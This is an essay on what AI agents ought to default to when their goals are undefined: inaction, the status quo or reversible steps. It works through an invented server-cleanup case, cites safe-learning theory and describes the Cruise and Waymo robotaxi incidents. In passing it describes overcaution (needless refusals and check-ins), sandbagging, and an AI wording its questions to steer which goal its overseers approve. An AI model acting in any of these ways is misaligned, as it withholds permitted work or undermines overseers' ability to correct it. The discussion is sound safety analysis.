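# Inaction, Reversibility and the Status Quo as Defaults When an AI's Intended Behavior Is Undefined

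## What a default is for, and when instructions run out

People give artificial intelligence systems tasks using concepts such as "unused file", "customer", "harm" and "person". Sooner or later, a system meets a situation that those concepts do not cover. A default policy, or fallback policy, is what a system does when its instructions do not determine what it should do, and designers have to choose it in advance. Under most proposals, the system does nothing, keeps things as they are, or takes only steps that somebody can undo. In some situations these policies lead to opposite actions, even though they sound similar.

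AI companies already give their models preferences of this kind. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company wants its models to favor reversible approaches and minimize irreversible actions, while balancing this against finishing the task quickly and well. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) lists actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm among the things Claude should not do even if someone asks. OpenAI also uses the word "default" more broadly, for a model's "best guess" when a user or developer has stated no preference, for instance about tone. Such a guess assumes that a preference exists, and the harder case is when nobody has formed one.

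### The server example

An invented case, the server example, illustrates this difficulty. A company rents a server and tells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) to remove unused programs and to harm no one. The agent finds a program that no employee has opened for months. The program keeps a running memory of its past, answers questions about itself, and may or may not count as a person.

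The lease on the server ends in 6 hours, and the hosting company then erases the disk. The agent has written to its human overseer, who will reply in 10 hours. Renewal costs $40 an hour, so covering the four-hour gap would cost $160. The agent can do one of five things:

- let the lease lapse;
- renew the lease;
- pause the program and save its state, that is, a full record from which it could resume, on storage that outlasts the lease;
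- copy the program to another machine and leave it running there;
- delete the program.

### Missing facts, ambiguous goals and failed concepts

An agent in this position could lack several different things. It might lack a fact, such as whether anyone still uses the program, which it could probably find in the access logs.

It might also not know what its employer meant by "unused". The word could cover any program that no employee has opened lately, or only programs that no other software depends on. Each reading is a clear goal, the person who wrote the instruction had one of them in mind, and asking will reveal which. Anthropic gives a similar case. A business tells Claude to respond only in formal English, and a customer writes in French. The business may have cared about formality and forgotten that some customers write in other languages, or it may have wanted English whatever the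 customer writes. Anthropic advises considering what the business most plausibly wanted and, if the context doesn't help, perhaps answering formally in both languages. That works because both possible goals are well defined and one reply can satisfy both. When no single reply can, the AI can follow OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) by working out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and asking.

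Training can produce the same ambiguity without any unclear wording. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an agent that learned the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. By the end of training, it collected the coin about 95% of the time. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. "Get the coin" and "reach the wall" had fitted the training levels equally well. The designers knew which of the two they wanted, but training had not conveyed this to the agent.

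Even if the agent on the server had read every log and its employer had fully explained "unused", the agent could not tell whether deleting the program would harm someone. Neither could the employer, who wrote "harm no one" with human beings in mind and never had to decide whether a program could count as someone. This is concept failure, in which the concepts used to state a goal no longer determine a single answer. More information about the program may help people decide, but it does not itself contain the answer.

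It is easy to overlook this condition when writing rules for agents. Plaut and colleagues tested a prompt that required language-model agents to quit a task under certain conditions. Needing more information about the current situation was one condition, and needing more information about what the agent should be doing was another. Neither quite fits a case where the information does not exist. (A further condition, that the agent cannot rule out negative consequences, would probably catch the server example anyway.)

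Concepts failed long before computers existed. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, the philosopher Hartry Field asks whether "heavier than", as people used it before Newton, stood for having greater mass or having greater weight. Both relations put objects in the same order at any one place on Earth, so those speakers never needed to choose between them. But an object on the Moon can have more mass and less weight than an object on Earth. Interviewing speakers from before Newton would not reveal which relation they had meant.

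### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, calls the underlying change "model splintering". In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong defines it as what happens when the features or concepts on which someone built a goal break down. In the interview's example, people once had a single notion of hot and cold, which has since split into the physicist's temperature (the derivative of energy with respect to entropy) and the sensation. A metal bench and a wooden bench in the same winter air have the same physical temperature, but the metal one feels colder. The instruction "Sit on the warmer bench" therefore means the wooden bench if "warmer" refers to the sensation, but has no answer if it refers to physical temperature.

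Armstrong treats splintering as a matter of degree. A car in a new color is a mild case because everyone still calls it a car. In the most extreme cases, the basic inventory of what exists changes, and it may be quite unclear how an old goal applies.

Happiness, discussed in Armstrong's *Reward splintering for AI design*, is closer to the server example. The word covers several features that usually occur together: a sense of well-being, certain brain chemicals, smiling, saying "I am happy" in surveys, and a continuous identity, which usually goes unstated. Cases get harder to judge as these features separate. People with frozen face muscles cannot smile, but they can certainly be happy. People with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories, are a less clear case. Armstrong considers a simple program that prints "I am happy" forever a judgment call. Armstrong's personal instinct is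 to include the people with amnesia in the concept and exclude the program.

The definition of "happiness" matters more when the word is part of a goal than when it is only a descriptive label, because it then determines who counts. Armstrong points out that if people with amnesia lack "true happiness", then an AI whose goal is happiness may freely sacrifice their happiness to other ends. Likewise, ruling that the program on the server is not a person removes it from the protection of "harm no one".

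Some splits between features do no harm. Armstrong imagines an AI that earns reward when people click a button to say they were happy with an interaction. Later it begins to track smiles as well. While smiles and clicks coincide almost perfectly, it doesn't matter which one the goal was "really" about. The difference matters once smiling people leave before reaching the survey, or bored people click at random.

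Armstrong regards such moments as good times to be conservative, and names asking people for more information as the other obvious response. A reader's comment on Armstrong's earlier post, *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, gives one argument for conservatism. A system that is good at maximizing will bring about whichever outcome it rates highest. If it badly overrates a strange outcome, people get that outcome, whereas if it underrates one, they only miss something good. A low estimate is therefore safer. The argument seems sound, but it assumes that missing out is never itself a disaster, and on the server, missing the chance to renew could be one.

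Asking has a weakness specific to concept failure. When people have no settled view, their answer may depend on how the question is worded. Armstrong considers an AI that can ask either of two questions, can predict the answer to each, and knows the answers would give it very different goals. By choosing the question, the AI comes close to choosing its own goal and getting people to approve it. Similarly, when the server's overseer replies in 10 hours, they will be closer to making a decision than reporting a view they already held, and the wording of the agent's message may influence that decision.

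The post on ambiguous situations also proposes a way to decide which situations to enter. Armstrong's example is a race of willing slaves, for whom "willing" and "slave" no longer fit together as they do for us. Once such beings exist, there is no point in freeing them against their wishes, but it would have been better not to create them. Armstrong therefore suggests automatically penalizing any situation in which the associations of a strong preference no longer hold, though other considerations can outweigh the penalty. Armstrong calls this an explicit status quo bias and defends it as prudent. One commenter was uneasy about privileging the present, since people with other values could use the same argument to stay as they are. Armstrong replied that the rule fixes people's current values as the starting point but leaves the world free to change. The penalty doesn't help the agent on the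 server, which is already in such a situation.

### Noticing the situation and responding to it

Plaut separates two research questions: how a system can detect that it is in unfamiliar or uncertain territory, and what it should do once it has. Detection is the trigger. Armstrong proposes a measure for it. Take every candidate goal r that fits the training data, and give it a weight f(r) that is larger the better it fits and the simpler it is. Let m(r) be the most the system could expect to achieve on r if it pursued r alone. The measure is then

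Σ f(r)·m(r) − m(Σ f(r)·r),

the weighted total from serving every candidate separately, minus the best that a single policy can achieve on the weighted mixture. If one policy suits all the candidates, the difference is zero. When it passes some threshold, the system treats its goal as splintered.

Invented scores for the server show how this works. The two candidates, "the program is a person" and "it is not", each get a weight of one half. If the program is not a person, deleting it scores 10 and keeping it scores 0. If it is a person, deleting it scores −100 and keeping it scores 0. Choosing the best act for each candidate separately scores 10 and 0, a weighted total of 5. The best single act for the mixture is to keep the program, which scores 0, so the measure is the difference, 5. It would still be 5 if a wrongful deletion scored minus one million. The measure tracks what the system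 forgoes by not knowing which candidate is right, so a designer who wants a trigger that is sensitive to catastrophe would need something more.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also difficult in practice. Plaut's group compared rules for when an agent playing the game CoinRun should hand control to a mentor. Some of the more sophisticated detection methods did no better than asking at random. One of the two best rules was to ask for help with a fixed probability at every time step, and Plaut notes that this succeeds only because running to the wrong place is harmless in CoinRun.

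A default policy specifies how an AI responds once something triggers it. A trigger that fires too often makes any default burdensome, but designers can compare defaults by assuming the trigger has fired, so the discussion from here on is about the response. Plaut suggests that the agent ask for help and, because people are slow to respond, act cautiously until help arrives, either by doing nothing or by following some fallback policy. The server example depends on the difference between those two options.

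### Three defaults that can conflict

Under an inaction default, the system does nothing at each time step (the no-op action) until someone instructs it further. Under a status quo default, it does whatever is necessary to keep things as they are, which may take a lot of activity and requires deciding what "as they are" refers to. Under a reversible or option-preserving default, it takes only steps that someone can later undo or that keep later choices open. The reason for this last default is option value, the expected gain from postponing an irreversible choice until people know more.

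Inaction and preservation can require different behavior. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss a vase on a conveyor belt that will carry it over the edge. The vase will fall if the agent does nothing, so the agent has to lift it off the belt to preserve it.

In the server case, the three defaults lead to different outcomes. Inaction lets the lease lapse, and the program is gone four hours before the overseer replies, as if the agent had deleted it. The status quo default renews the lease and spends $160 that nobody authorized. A reversible default can pause the program and save its state, so the program stops running but someone can start it again. Copying the program is less clearly reversible, because it may leave two possible persons where there was one, and the only way to undo it is to delete one of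 them.

### Writing a default as a penalty

Much of the technical work on these ideas comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical scores. A state, s, describes the world at one time step. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The reward, R(s), is the number the designer assigns to a state, and the system learns a policy that collects as much reward as it can.

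Lindner and colleagues divide the ideal reward into a part for the task and a part for everything else in the environment. Designers can usually anticipate the task part. The environment part would have to list everything that should stay as it is, and nobody can write that list. Impact regularization is a substitute for it: subtract from the agent's reward a penalty for how far it changes the world from some reference. In simplified notation, the agent then maximizes

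R(s) − λ · d(s, b).

Here b is the baseline, the state or course of events against which the designer measures change. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between the actual state and the baseline as a number. The penalty weight λ sets how much reward the agent gives up to avoid one unit of deviation.

Lindner and colleagues base the method on an assumption from earlier work by Rohin Shah and others, that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change is more likely to be bad than good. That is reasonable for a cleaning robot in a furnished house, but much less so after concept failure, because nobody arranged the server or its lease with a possible person in mind. The designer also still has to choose a default before the agent can calculate any penalty, because Lindner and colleagues define the baseline as the state that would result from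 a "default" or "safe" policy.

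## Choosing the default action

A designer choosing a default in advance has five main options. The agent can do nothing. It can refuse the task and tell someone that it has. It can bring its work to a safe stop, as an automated vehicle should when it cannot continue its trip. Engineers call the vehicle's stable, stopped state a minimal risk condition. The agent can also continue with the last behavior that a person approved, or it can ask someone what to do and wait for the answer.

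Each candidate works in some surroundings and fails in others:

| Default | What it requires of the surroundings | On the server |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Nothing bad happens while the agent is idle | The lease lapses and the hosting company erases the program |
| Refuse openly | Someone receives the refusal in time to act on it | The overseer reads the refusal four hours after the erasure |
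| Stop in a safe place | A safe stopping state exists and the agent can reach it | The agent pauses the program and saves its state on storage that outlasts the lease |
| Continue the last approved behavior | The approval still fits the circumstances | The agent goes on removing unused programs, perhaps including this one |
| Ask and wait | A competent person answers before the deadline, and waiting does no harm until then | The answer comes four hours too late |

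Doing nothing and refusing openly leave the server in the same state. But when an AI refuses openly, people know that it has not acted, which matters if somebody can still step in.

A safe stop usually requires action, though it is easy to confuse with doing nothing. A car in the fast lane has to change lanes and brake before it can stop on the shoulder. The agent on the server has to find storage, write the program's state to it and check the copy. A designer who chooses this default has to give the agent the skills and permissions to stop safely in the situations it understands least.

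Continuing the current behavior suits processes that have to keep running, such as a heating system that holds its last set temperature after losing contact with its controller. The weakness is that people approved the behavior with familiar circumstances in mind. The agent's employer, for example, approved removing unused programs before anyone had found one that might be a person.

### A hard-coded no-op

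Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed hard-coding the no-op (doing nothing) as a last resort. The AI would check every action it considers against a list of patterns. An action would pass only if it matched "I'm causing destruction" by less than 1%, "the supervisor wouldn't like this" by less than 1%, and so on for other patterns, such as changing the AI's own motivation and control systems. If no other action passed, the AI would do nothing, which its designers would have made acceptable in all cases.

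Byrnes makes this conditional on people keeping such an AI out of jobs that need fast decisions and in which inaction is dangerous, such as running the electric grid or driving a car. Byrnes expects people to want AI in those jobs eventually, and suggests that narrower, less powerful systems could do them in the meantime.

A related idea from Byrnes explains why a cautious AI needs a last resort. Most plans have several aspects, and the AI has to combine its ratings of them into one score. Suppose it rates deleting the program on the server 10 as tidying up and −100 as possibly killing someone. The plan scores 10 if the AI takes the highest rating, −45 if it takes the average and −100 if it takes the lowest. Taking the lowest is the most cautious rule, but it lets a single objection rule out a plan, so the AI will sometimes reject every plan it can think of.

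It may also do so far too often. If a harmless action had a 2% chance of failing each test by accident, a list of 50 independent tests would reject about 64% of harmless actions. Byrnes recognizes that the AI could become permanently unable to act, and wants it to look for evidence that a rejected action is acceptable, chiefly by consulting its supervisor. Because the AI might word its question to get the answer it wants, Byrnes would let it decide only whether to send a dump of its internal data. People would examine the data with interpretability tools, methods for working out what a model is computing, and then adjust the AI's motivations.

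One commenter objected that if an AI searches for plans that pass handwritten tests, it will find plans that pass them but violate criteria nobody wrote down. On this view, the tests can only screen plans the AI produced in some other way. The objection seems right, and the no-op doesn't fix this problem, because the AI falls back on it only when every plan fails the tests.

The server example exposes a different problem. Renewing the lease spends money that nobody authorized, and pausing, copying or deleting the program could each displease the supervisor. All four could easily exceed a 1% threshold, in which case the agent does nothing and the hosting company erases the program. If the designers had put the no-op through the same tests, it might well have failed the one about destruction. Hard-coding the no-op exempts it from testing, and only Byrnes's condition about jobs justifies the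 exemption. That condition is harder to meet than it looks, because tidying a server seems like a job in which inaction is safe unless someone notices when the lease ends.

### A model in which abstaining is always safe

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) is a mathematical study of when an agent should hold back. The agent has already learned a policy for its task, which works well in familiar situations but may fail in others. In each of T rounds, it observes a situation x, described by n numbers, and either abstains or commits to following the learned policy. The reward for abstaining is always 0, while the reward for committing is at most 1 and has no lower limit. This fits work such as surgery or driving, where a good decision has a limited benefit but a bad one can kill. In the terms used above, committing means continuing the last approved behavior.

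The point x = 0 represents a fully familiar situation, and the distance from it, ‖x‖, measures how unfamiliar a situation is. Liaw and Plaut assume that the reward for committing is positive at x = 0. They also assume that this reward changes gradually, differing between any two situations by at most a constant L times the distance between them. An agent that abstains learns nothing about the reward it would have received for committing.

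The agent's score is its regret, which is the better of the two available rewards minus the reward the agent received, summed over all rounds. Learning succeeds if regret is sublinear, meaning the average regret per round approaches zero as T grows.

#### Why caution is necessary

The first theorem concerns agents that act without checking how unfamiliar their situation is. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average of ‖x‖ infinite, there is a reward function for which every algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret.

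To prove it, let committing yield 1 − L‖x‖. Committing in the first round then loses at least L‖x‖ − 1 compared with abstaining, and the expected loss is infinite. For example, let L = 1 and let the distance be 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The losses are 1, 3, 7 and so on, and they contribute 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on to the expected loss. These contributions approach 1, so their sum is infinite.

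The theorem still applies if an algorithm commits only with some fixed probability, or first abstains for a fixed number of rounds. It also covers many standard learning algorithms, because they begin by trying every option once. But it depends on the average distance being infinite. If that average is finite, the expected loss from one careless commitment is at most L times the average, which is finite but may still be ruinous.

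#### Why caution is not enough

Under the second theorem, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if every situation is very unfamiliar. Liaw and Plaut place all situations at distance T and consider two possible worlds. In the good world, committing yields 1 everywhere. In the bad world, it yields 1 − L‖x‖, which is 1 − LT at that distance. The worlds are identical at x = 0, and an agent that has only abstained has seen only zeros, so it cannot tell which world it is in.

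Suppose a coin toss decides between the worlds, with L = 1 and T = 100. If the agent ever commits, it has a one-half chance of losing 99, so its expected regret is at least 49.5. If it never commits, it has a one-half chance of forgoing a reward of 1 in all 100 rounds, so its expected regret is 50. Both figures grow in proportion to T, so the average regret per round does not shrink. Liaw and Plaut conclude that the agent should always abstain in such a setting.

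#### The trusted-region algorithm

Most settings lie between these extremes, with some situations close to what the agent knows and others far away. For these, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that draws a trusted region around x = 0 with radius ln T and divides it into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)). It works as follows:

- Outside the trusted region, the agent always abstains.
- Inside it, the agent commits and keeps a running average of the rewards in each cube.
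- The agent stops committing in a cube, permanently, once the average is so low that neither noise nor variation within the cube could explain it if committing were worthwhile there.

The agent is therefore quite bold inside the region, since it always commits in a cube it has never tried. The risk is small because rewards change gradually and a mistake there loses at most about L ln T in reward. With a million rounds and L = 1, that is about 14 units out of a possible million.

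If the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, expected regret is at most on the order of

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where σ² measures the noise in the rewards. The first term is the cost of learning inside the trusted region. The second is the cost of abstaining outside it, which is at most 1 per round. Both grow more slowly than T, so regret is sublinear. In the setting of the second theorem every situation lies outside the region, the probability is 1, and the guarantee disappears, as it has to.

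The guarantee is weak in practice. An agent that never acts has a regret of at most T, because the reward for committing is never more than 1 per round. With the hidden constants set to 1 and the second term ignored, the bound for n = 1 falls below T only after about 24 million rounds. It takes far longer with more dimensions, and Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the bound is most meaningful when n is small. The agent must also be given L and σ² in advance.

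The trusted region grows with T because a longer run gives the agent more time to make up for a mistake. As Liaw and Plaut point out, any given error stops being catastrophic in their model once T is large enough. But nobody can make up for a death by performing well for longer, so the model does not fully capture irreversible harm, and this limitation matters more for choosing a default.

#### What depends on the zero

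All these results assume that abstaining gives a reward of 0 in every situation. They depend on the agent knowing the reward for abstaining in advance, and on that reward not falling as situations become stranger, but it doesn't have to be 0. If it were always -5, a designer could add 5 to every reward and proceed as before, provided that committing in familiar situations still beat abstaining.

The result depends on this assumption. Suppose the roles are reversed, so that committing always has a payoff of 1 and abstaining has a payoff of −L‖x‖, which makes inaction more harmful in less familiar situations. The trusted-region algorithm still abstains everywhere outside its region. If the average distance is infinite, the algorithm's expected regret is now infinite too, for the same reason as the reckless agent's in the first theorem.

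The server is closer to this reversed case. Letting the lease lapse erases the program just as deleting it would, so its value can't simply be set to 0. Using the scores from the first section, it is worth 10 if the program is not a person and −100 if it is.

Plaut allows a broader reading, in which abstaining means following any fallback policy known to be safe, even if it yields little reward. On the server, pausing the program and saving its state might qualify. The theorems would then apply to a choice between pausing and deleting, but only if pausing was already known to be safe. Much other research on safe learning also assumes a trusted fallback action, and some assumes that the fallback meets the safety requirements by a known margin.

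### Asking a mentor for help

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use the "Heaven or Hell" problem to explain why an agent needs some assumption of this kind. An agent has two actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever, and the other leads to a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. The agent has no information about which is which. It cannot learn by trying both, because it can never leave the first state it enters, so it can only guess. The agent could avoid this problem if it had a safe way to abstain or someone to ask.

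*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that can query a mentor in any round, and the mentor shows what they would do in that situation. Each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it altogether. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor. It can still transfer advice between similar situations because the paper assumes local generalization, meaning that using the mentor's action from one situation in another lowers the payoff by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

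An agent that asks its mentor for help in only a vanishing share of rounds is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and uses a coin toss to set which of two actions is safe in each, so a query reveals the safe action only for its own section. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, with L = 1. At least 90% of the sections never receive a query, and the agent guesses wrong about half the time in those, making about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the rounds.

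The agent can do much better if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern simple enough to learn. The agent has to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must have a finite Littlestone or VC dimension, which are standard measures of how many arbitrary patterns a set of rules can fit. If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also not be too concentrated in a few places. Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that makes the expected gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe approach zero as T grows. The share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor also approaches zero.

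The algorithm combines an ordinary learning method, which keeps mistakes rare, with a check for unfamiliarity, which limits the harm from each mistake. The learning method proposes an action, and the agent looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor does. Otherwise it follows the proposal. It also asks at random now and then to keep learning.

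The 2025 paper extends this to environments in which actions permanently change what happens later and the agent must also earn reward. Both the regret and the number of queries are then at most on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms and constants. Over a million steps, that is about 32,000 queries (3% of steps) when n = 1 and about 530,000 (53%) when n = 10. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds barely sublinear when n is large and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to measure the distance between situations perfectly.

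Two further assumptions fail on the server. Both models assume that the mentor answers within the same time step, but the overseer needs 10 hours. They also assume that the mentor has a fixed policy, so there is a definite answer to learn. After concept failure there may be no such answer, and a guarantee of doing nearly as well as the mentor helps little when the mentor doesn't know what to do either.

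Asking is never a complete default, because the designer must also specify what the agent does while it waits for an answer. Liaw and Plaut give this as one reason for studying agents that cannot ask. In the server case, it seems best for the agent to write to the overseer, then pause the program and save its state while it waits. This keeps the question open until someone can answer it and commits the company to less than renewing the lease would.

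### What developers tell their models

Current models can quit a task when told they may. Plaut's group tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks involving software tools, and another language model graded each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. A prompt that listed conditions for quitting raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. A prompt that merely mentioned the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. Plaut notes, however, that the experiment had no comparison prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement.

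Anthropic warns against treating such stops as harmless. Its constitution for Claude states that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and that the risks of overcaution are as real as the risks of harm. It says that failing to help has drawbacks in most cases, though they are sometimes worth accepting. Some of the drawbacks it lists are lost benefits, such as information that a user doesn't get, which Liaw and Plaut's model already counts as regret. Others, such as damage to Anthropic's reputation, would push the reward for abstaining below 0.

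The constitution is more permissive about stopping on request. If Anthropic itself wants Claude to pause or stop, Claude should comply and voice any disagreement, because such a "null action" seldom does harm and the ability to order one is a valuable safeguard. The second reason does not apply when an AI stops on its own initiative. People benefit from knowing that they can always halt a system, even if a particular halt is a mistake, but they do not get this benefit when a system mistakenly halts itself.

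Anthropic also wants Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but it counts checking in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks as a sign of overcaution. It generally holds actions that nobody requested to a higher standard than requested ones. In an undefined situation, every active default is an action that nobody requested, so the higher standard would apply both to renewing the lease and to pausing the program.

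OpenAI's guidance leans toward proceeding with the task. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI expects agents with underspecified instructions to fill in details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Besides the clarifying questions mentioned earlier, the October 2025 Model Spec covers tasks that a model understands but might carry out badly. For these, it recommends controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds (OpenAI, 2025).

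For ordinary gaps in its instructions, an agent can sensibly guess what its employer would want. Someone who asks for a tidy server has not said what to call the log file and does not want a message about it. But the employer has no preference about whether a program counts as someone, so the agent has nothing to guess. Only the advice about side effects still applies, and it favors pausing the program over deleting it.

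### Declining openly

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude still has to act when it refuses a task. It should be a "transparent conscientious objector", which means it may keep its reasons to itself but must make clear that it is not helping, or not helping fully. It must not sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse work while implying that it is the best it can do. Even when a business has restricted what Claude may discuss, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and it should refer them to emergency services or give basic safety information if someone's life is at risk.

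A refusal is safe only if somebody else knows about the decision and can take it over. If the agent on the server skips the program and reports that the cleanup is finished, its employer has no reason to think about the lease. The agent should instead report that it paused one program rather than deleting it, because it cannot tell whether deletion would harm someone. It should also give the location of the saved state and warn that the disk will be erased in six hours. The report should go to everyone with the authority to renew the lease, since one of them may read it before the overseer does.

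## Checking whether doing nothing is safe

Liaw and Plaut's model and Byrnes's hard-coded no-op both depend on inaction being safe. Designers can check this with an idle-agent test. They run the situation forward, in a simulation or on paper, with the agent doing nothing for as long as help takes to arrive, and count the harm.

### The idle-agent test

The test covers a period, T, which should end when somebody can change the outcome, and that may be later than when they reply. If an overseer answers after five hours and needs two more to get a payment approved, T is seven hours. The estimate of T should also be pessimistic, because replies can take 10 minutes on average even if one in 20 takes three hours.

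"Doing nothing" needs a definition too. Suppose a car is traveling at 65 miles an hour when its software can no longer detect the lane. A literal no-op would send no commands to the steering or the brakes, though nobody proposes this default for cars. The car would cover about 95 feet every second and leave the road at the next bend. A remote assistant who needed 10 seconds to respond would be too late, because the car would already have traveled about 950 feet.

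Doing nothing could instead mean stopping in the lane, in which case T lasts until somebody moves the car. Suppose this takes 20 minutes, 1,500 vehicles an hour use the lane, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the stopped car. About 500 vehicles would approach, so the chance of a collision is about 5%. If the risk per vehicle is a hundred times smaller on the shoulder, the chance there is about 0.05%. Changing lanes to get there might add 0.1%, for a total of about 0.15%. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones are similar, the car should keep driving long enough to reach the shoulder.

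On the server, T is 10 hours but the lease ends after 6, so inaction fails the test. If the overseer could reply within three hours, inaction would pass, with time left to renew the lease. The program would be the same in both cases, so a designer can't tell whether inaction is safe by studying the program alone.

Nobody has settled whether erasing the program harms anyone, so the harm is hard to count. The agent can still predict that the disk will be blank before the answer comes, and count the erasure as a possible harm.

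Finding that doing nothing is unsafe does not show that any particular action is better. The agent has to predict the results of each alternative over the same period, and its predictions may be poor in a situation it doesn't understand. Deadlines are often easier to predict than other consequences, though. For example, an agent that can't identify a program can usually still find out when a lease ends.

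### Systems that are safe when they stop

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it enters a harmless state when something breaks. In a typical elevator, a spring presses the brake closed and electric power holds it open, so a power cut stops the car. A fail-operational system has to keep working after a fault, because stopping would be dangerous. Airliners therefore carry duplicate flight computers. Whether stopping is safe also depends on the surroundings, since stopping an elevator between floors is much less safe if the building is on fire.

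Automated cars need some of both. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a car enters a minimal risk condition, a stable stop, to reduce the risk of a crash. In one of SAE's examples, a car loses its main electrical supply and uses backup power to reach this condition. In another, a computing module fails and a redundant one takes over. The car has to be fail-operational long enough to reach a safe place to stop.

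The definition doesn't specify where a car should stop, so it may leave the active lanes, return to a depot or stop where it is. Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition* contrasts two cases. A highway car with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor) might halt at once. Both choices seem reasonable, the shuttle's because it is already moving slowly and can no longer detect what is ahead.

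Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, identified a problem with this flexibility in a post for Stanford CIS (2022). If a minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can reach under its current circumstances, every system that manages to stop has reached one. Smith proposed separating two ideas:

- The attainable condition is the best state that the driving system can reach, given its own faults and limits.
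- The expected condition is the state that a working driving system should reach, given the road and the rest of the vehicle.

If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driving system could get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both the best the system can do and the expected condition. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the system can do, but the expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder. Smith counts this as a failure of the driving system, though an understandable one.

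The same separation helps on the server. An agent with no permission to use outside storage may have no better option than to let the lease lapse. But outside storage exists, and an agent with the right permissions could have paused the program safely, so the fault lies with whoever set the permissions.

Regulators have not fully dealt with this problem. In its comment *ADS* (2026), the engineering body SAE noted that a draft United Nations regulation for automated driving would not require companies to report that a car had stopped in an unsafe location. The draft also uses the term "mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate than "minimal risk condition" because a stop can reduce a risk without making it minimal.

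### Cruise: a pull-over that caused harm

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped in less than two seconds.

The car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition. It dragged the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath, for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. The maneuver ended early because the software detected a wheel slipping. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

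Remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still moving. Emergency crews arrived after about eight minutes and asked that the car stay in place until they had freed the pedestrian. If the car had stayed still from the start, it would have blocked a lane on a street with a 25-mile-an-hour limit. That would have been minor compared with the injuries from the dragging, so with the facts known afterward, inaction was clearly the better default.

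The software did not have those facts. It described the event as a side impact with nobody under the car, and an idle-agent test based on that description could easily have favored pulling over. Koopman recommends that before a vehicle moves, its system should know unambiguously where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be under the vehicle. Koopman also thinks a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision is justified, even under public pressure to keep traffic moving.

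Before the crash, Cruise had faced intense criticism over robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that this may have led its engineers to favor moving quickly out of the way. After the crash, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay still in similar cases (Krisher, 2023).

### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

Two years later, stationary cars were the problem. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo, which runs robotaxis there, designs them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

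Sometimes, however, a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that a car waits until an assistant responds, usually promptly. This time, so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed.

Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. But according to Waymo's filing, only 829 vehicles were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so the SFCTA's figure probably counts stoppages, with some cars stopping more than once.

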